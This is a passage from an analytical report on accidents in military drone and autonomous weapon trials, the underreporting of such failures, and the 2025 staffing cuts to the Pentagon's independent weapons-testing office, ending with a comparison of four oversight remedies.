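The Army had wanted an initial Watchkeeper capability by June 2010, but the aircraft was not released for military flying until February 2014. The two trainees at Boscombe Down were on an accelerated path to become instructors for the January course. Yet the false landing came from an old design choice. Software certification was stricter than the programme had expected, which caused part of the delay, but it did not remove the flaw.

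The crew also had a time limit on the day of the second crash, as they had agreed to land between 15:30 and 16:00. They selected Master Override at about 15:45, and the aircraft crashed at 15:50. It had enough fuel to keep flying, having taken off with about 14 hours' worth and flown for less than five. But the fog was forecast to thicken, which was a good reason not to wait, and there is no statement in the published narrative that the agreed time affected their choice.

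The suspicion of haste in the Lohatlha case comes from a comment quoted in MountainRunner's *Robot kills 9, injuries 14* within days of the accident. The speaker said that South Africa's arms-buying agency had funded projects one year at a time in the 1990s, so programmes were often rushed, and that he or she would not be surprised by "major shortcuts" in qualifying the gun's upgrades. This was a guess, and it fits a software fault better than the broken part that the board later found.

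### Accidents that never become public

Several of these failures became public almost by chance. Reuters obtained an internal test summary for Altius, and an Instagram account run by an Army veteran posted the video of the Ghost X. Anduril did not announce the damage to Fury's engine. When reporters asked in September about the timing of Fury's first flight, Luckey blamed the delay on rigorous Air Force ground testing. Britain did not disclose the loss of two Watchkeepers in early 2017 until an admiral mentioned it that September, according to The Register's *Two drones, two crashes in two months* (2017).

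Civilian investigators can make the details of an accident public. In August 2025, a drone returning from a US military exercise in Alaska lost power and hit a bluff while its operator was trying to land it on a beach. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates civil air accidents, publicly described what happened while the exercise was still going on (Juneau Empire, 2025). A similar crash inside a closed military range might have gone unreported.

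Near misses are even harder to count. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Service Inquiry (SI)* says that Britain holds these inquiries after incidents that cause death or serious injury. The Watchkeeper reports show that the loss of an expensive aircraft can also lead to one. If a Watchkeeper had pitched down at 200 feet and recovered, engineers would have learned much the same thing as from a crash, but the public would probably never have known about it.

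Accident databases have the same gaps and add errors of their own. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor with partly machine-written summaries. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025) lists crashes, a fire and property damage. A later entry, *AI Weapons Malfunctions and Escalation Risks at Anduril*, mentions the fire but states that no actual harm has been reported, and classifies the case as a hazard. Someone counting accidents would therefore get a different total depending on which label they trusted.

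Successful trials can also go unreported. In January 2026 a Swedish drone picked out an armoured vehicle on a snowy range and dropped an explosive on it. A pilot was on standby but did not need to intervene. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that BAE Systems Bofors, which runs the drone programme, left the strike out of its account of the event.

The number of known accidents is a poor measure of safety unless the total number of trials is also known. Suppose 10 of one company's 1,000 tests fail, and 5 of another's 100. If two failures at each company become public, their records will look the same, even though the second company's failure rate is five times as high. A famous company such as Anduril may also look worse than an obscure one because more reporters are watching it.

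The same problem affects claims about deadlines. Suppose eight of ten known accidents happened in programmes with fixed dates. If eight of every ten trials have a fixed date, one would expect that result even if dates made no difference. To measure the effect of deadlines, someone would need to count the safe trials too, with and without a fixed date, and compare trials of similar difficulty. No armed force appears to publish such a count.

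## Independent testers and their power to object

Most officials who approve a field trial work for an organisation that wants the trial to happen. The main exception at the Pentagon is DOT&E, its independent test office. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it to about a quarter of its authorised civilian posts. The cuts weaken scrutiny of a weapon before the military buys it in quantity. They probably affect a drone boat's first trials less, because DOT&E had little say over those even before the cuts.

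### What Congress allowed the office to do

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 so that somebody outside the armed services would judge whether their weapons worked. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* recounts that M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York gun had failed embarrassingly in tests. The Senate backed the idea 91 to 5. In 1986 Congress added oversight of live fire tests, after unrealistic tests of how well the Army's Bradley armoured vehicle would survive an attack.

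The law gives the Director some protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president appoints a civilian, regardless of party, and the Senate must confirm the choice. The president can dismiss the Director but has to explain why to both houses of Congress. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, the Director can also take a concern straight to the secretary of defense without anyone's permission.

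DOT&E approves the operational test plans for the programmes it oversees, checks that the tests take place and reports on the results. Its strongest power is over timing, because *10 U.S.C. § 4171* bars a major weapon from going beyond low-rate production (the small first batches) until its initial operational test is complete. The Director can therefore delay full production by refusing to approve a poor test plan.

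But the weapon only has to complete the test, not pass it. If DOT&E reports that a drone misses half its targets, the secretary can still order 10,000 of them, though the report makes that order harder to defend to Congress.

### Trials that never reach DOT&E

The office keeps an oversight list of the programmes whose testing it follows. According to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, the law requires the list to include programmes above a certain cost and any others that the secretary designates as major, and the Director may add more. A cheap drone that the military buys in several small batches may never reach the cost threshold.

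Even a programme on DOT&E's oversight list can run trials for years before DOT&E has to approve anything. The Director may advise on developmental tests but can't run them, and has no general power over experiments or demonstrations. The office also doesn't sign the safety release or accept the risk for a day at sea. In June 2025, a drone boat capsized its support boat during an outing that doesn't seem to have been an operational test, so a bigger DOT&E would probably not have prevented the accident.

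The office can still affect early trials indirectly. A programme manager who expects a strict operational test in two years has a good reason to look for faults now. The manager has less reason to do so if they expect the programme to stay off the list.

### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any function that was redundant or not required by law. He cut its civilian posts to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. He left it only one position in the Senior Executive Service, the top grade of career officials, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

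Published accounts of the cut range from half to three-quarters because they start from different staff counts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* reported 94 employees before the cut, and 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader after it. Another reported figure is 118 civilian employees.

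| Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| 126 authorised civilian posts, including vacancies | 30 civilian posts | 76% |
| 118 civilian employees | 30 civilian posts | 75% |
| 106 filled civilian posts | 30 civilian posts | 72% |
| 94 staff | 30 civilians and 15 military personnel | 52% |

The figure of 126 is the right starting point for the size of the office on paper, and 106 for the number of civilians actually doing the work. The other two figures are harder to explain, but they may come from different dates or different ways of counting military staff.

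The 2025 plan set a total of 45 civilians and military personnel. By January 2026 the office had won back some posts and had 45 civilian posts alone, so the two figures are easy to confuse. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the recovery was uneven. The cyber team fell from ten posts to five and returned to nine, while the team for land and expeditionary warfare fell from 19 to four and had recovered only to five.

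Hegseth's order also led DOT&E to close two directorates, including one for policy and emerging technologies. That closure is poorly timed, because the armed services are buying more AI and methods for testing it still have to be worked out.

### What GAO found and what staff feared

GAO audited the reorganisation from January to June 2026. It compared staffing data from before and after the order, read documents, and interviewed officials at DOT&E and elsewhere in the Pentagon. The audit is good evidence about the office's capacity, but it provides little evidence about whether troops have received worse equipment, because GAO did not retest any weapons.

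GAO concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of DOT&E's oversight. The officers who assess individual programmes told the auditors that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. One of the gaps was in electronic warfare, which matters for drones that have to work under jamming. The office also lost access to a central store of test data for about two months when the contractor support stopped.

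These officers were not neutral, because they had watched colleagues lose their jobs, but the workload figures support their account. DOT&E's oversight list shrank by 35%, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, while its civilian posts fell by a much larger percentage. There were about two programmes per post before the cuts, nearly six when staffing was lowest and nearly four after it partly recovered. The average load on assessing officers is heavier than these ratios, because the posts include administrative staff.

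DOT&E removed some programmes from the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and others because it decided they no longer needed oversight, so the shorter list doesn't by itself prove neglect. GAO did not publish how many programmes fell into each group.

The staff also feared that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, and that the armed services would use the faster middle tier of acquisition to avoid operational and live fire tests they would otherwise have to run. GAO reported both fears but did not confirm a case of either.

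The second fear is plausible. In February 2026 DOT&E was watching only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of them. GAO found in its annual review of weapons programmes that the Pentagon was using the middle tier more, and that some programmes had entered it with immature technology. But the low number being watched doesn't show that any of the others skipped a test, and nobody can tell how much of the gap the cuts caused without a comparable figure from before May 2025.

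The law that sets out DOT&E's duties does not mention middle-tier programmes. The Pentagon's own rules give the office a role in approving some of these programmes' demonstration plans, but the board created by the AI strategy of January 2026 can waive rules not set by law. GAO therefore asked Congress to consider writing middle-tier oversight into the statute. This seems the most useful of its suggestions for military AI, because so many prototypes are developed as middle-tier programmes.

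### The case for a smaller office

Hegseth wrote in his memo that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the reorganisation would save more than $300 million a year. In a speech that November, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

The argument about redundancy is partly sound, because each service has its own operational testers, who still plan and run the trials, and the Army's test command still issues safety releases. The people who keep a chase boat at a safe distance never worked for DOT&E, so safety on the day of a trial may be unaffected.

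The argument is weaker when applied to honest reporting. A service's testers answer to the leaders of the service that wants the weapon, and Congress created DOT&E because it did not trust that arrangement. Rank also matters, because a general can more easily ignore an objection from someone several levels down. DOT&E's deputy directors used to have roughly the standing of a two-star general, but after the reorganisation the office gave their duties to officers of a lower grade, on top of their existing work.

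The Pentagon's studies of late programmes found that testing itself was seldom the main cause of delay. If they are right, speed is a poor reason for the cuts. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but where the law still requires DOT&E's approval, having fewer people to read test plans can delay it.

The saving is small compared with the spending that the office oversees, equal to about 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion that the Pentagon has proposed for 2027. Two members of Congress estimated that the programmes dropped from the list in August 2025 were worth at least $74.5 billion. If weaker oversight let through faults that cost 0.5% of that sum to repair, the repairs would cost about $370 million, more than a year's saving. Nobody knows whether this will happen, and the Pentagon has not published the analysis behind its own figure.

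Defenders of DOT&E also overstate their case. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote in *Follow Up Letter to the Department of Defense on Weapons Testing* (2025) that DOT&E had found faults in the MRAP armoured vehicle, and that the resulting improvements had saved more than 2,000 lives. DOT&E's work did lead to improvements, but most of the protection came from the vehicle's basic design, so DOT&E can't take credit for every life the MRAP saved.

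### The Pentagon's answers to Congress

The same letter, sent in October 2025, accused the Pentagon of misleading Congress. On 5 August the department had told Warren that 251 programmes were on the oversight list. Two days later DOT&E posted a new list, dated 31 July, with 94 fewer. The department may have meant to mislead her, or the official who drafted the reply may have used an old list. A spokesperson declined to comment, saying the department does not discuss congressional correspondence, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs*.

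The Pentagon gave only technical comments on GAO's draft. Congress had asked DOT&E to report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of passing the 2026 spending law. DOT&E missed that deadline and still had not reported by May.

By 31 July 2026 the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website. A defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A capable adversary will already have copies of the old reports, which had been public for years, though the worry is reasonable in principle because software can now combine thousands of scattered details with little effort. Responsible Statecraft found that many of the old reports were still available to anyone with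 the direct link, and POGO has posted links to them. The change mainly affects future reports and people who don't know where to find the old ones.

Senator Warren and Representative Norcross wrote again on 12 August 2026, on their own behalf, putting 26 questions to Hegseth and requesting answers by 26 August (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They asked how DOT&E decides which programmes to drop, whether defence companies had helped to choose them, and when the reports would return. They also asked how the Pentagon's planning accounted for the services reducing their own test capabilities. Large reductions would weaken the claim that service testers can fill the gap. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a reply.

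### What the defence bills would change

Congress has already tried to protect the office's funding. Section 904 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the duties set by law. Critics can cite this requirement if they think a request is too small, but the secretary decides how much is enough, and the act does not guarantee any particular number of testers.

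The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as reported by its armed services committee in June, would go further. It would require the Director to have enough deputies, all from the Senior Executive Service, which would restore the rank they lost. It would also make the under secretary for research and engineering certify each year whether the services' budgets for developmental testing are adequate, and the secretary would have to tell Congress about any that were not. Most early faults appear in developmental tests, so this could help field trials more than anything done for DOT&E. The weakness is that the same under secretary watches the monthly demonstrations of the Pentagon's fast AI projects, and so has an interest in their progress.

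The bill would also give the Navy 180 days from passage to take steps to ensure that its uncrewed boats can operate autonomously when communications fail. A boat that keeps going without a radio link can't be stopped remotely. The Navy would have to brief Congress on how such boats keep to their safety limits and end their missions, but this section of the bill doesn't require an independent tester to check.

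None of this had become law by mid-November. The House and Senate were still negotiating, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain after elections that will give Democrats control of both chambers.

### Four remedies compared

Restoring DOT&E would do little for the trials it never sees. Other remedies could reach them, and each would have suited a different failure.

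| Remedy | Where it might have helped | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets for testers | The Osprey, whose managers cut tests to recover cost and schedule | A secretary who cuts the testers' budget |
| Published waivers | The Osprey's operational test, which began with many known shortfalls | Managers who rewrite the criteria |
| A right to stop a trial | The collision in July 2025, when one boat stalled while another was moving fast | An accident that takes seconds |
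| Incident reports shared between companies | The gun at Lohatlha, whose maker knew that a pin had broken abroad | Companies that hide near misses |

A separate trials budget stops a programme manager from using that money to cover an overrun. It doesn't restore lost time, so a team may have the money for 300 runs but time for only 75. It also doesn't protect testers from more senior officials, as DOT&E's experience shows.

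Publishing waivers would do little harm. Each entry could name the criterion, the official who signed and the expiry date, and leave out anything that would help an enemy. An entry such as "stop command not tested on two boats" reveals very little, particularly if it is published after the trial. But once waivers are embarrassing, managers will prefer to loosen a criterion rather than request a waiver. The register should therefore also include late changes to the criteria.

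A right to stop a trial is the most direct protection for people nearby. DOT&E is badly placed to use it, because an office with 45 civilian posts can't send someone to every dock. A range safety officer or service tester is already there, and needs only the authority to stop the trial and a career that does not depend on the programme. Needless stops would be worth accepting. If a stop costs an extra range day at $150,000, and a serious accident costs $20 million, as in the ten-boat example, stopping pays for itself even if only one stop in 133 prevents an accident. Stopping a trial already under way would have been too late for the captain in June 2025, so the right has to include the power to refuse permission to leave the dock.

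Shared incident reports would help companies recognise faults that are too rare for one company to identify alone. Suppose five companies each make 200 outings with the same model of boat, and an engine controller malfunctions on an average of one outing in 200. An engineer who sees this once may call it a glitch, but will probably investigate if it happens twice. Each company has a 26% chance of seeing it at least twice. If they pool their reports from all 1,000 outings, the chance rises to 96%.

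Civil aviation made it easier to admit failures by having NASA, which does not license pilots or airlines, collect confidential reports and share the lessons without naming anyone. A military version could work the same way, but it would also need to record how often each system was used, because otherwise the company that reported its failures most honestly would look the most dangerous.
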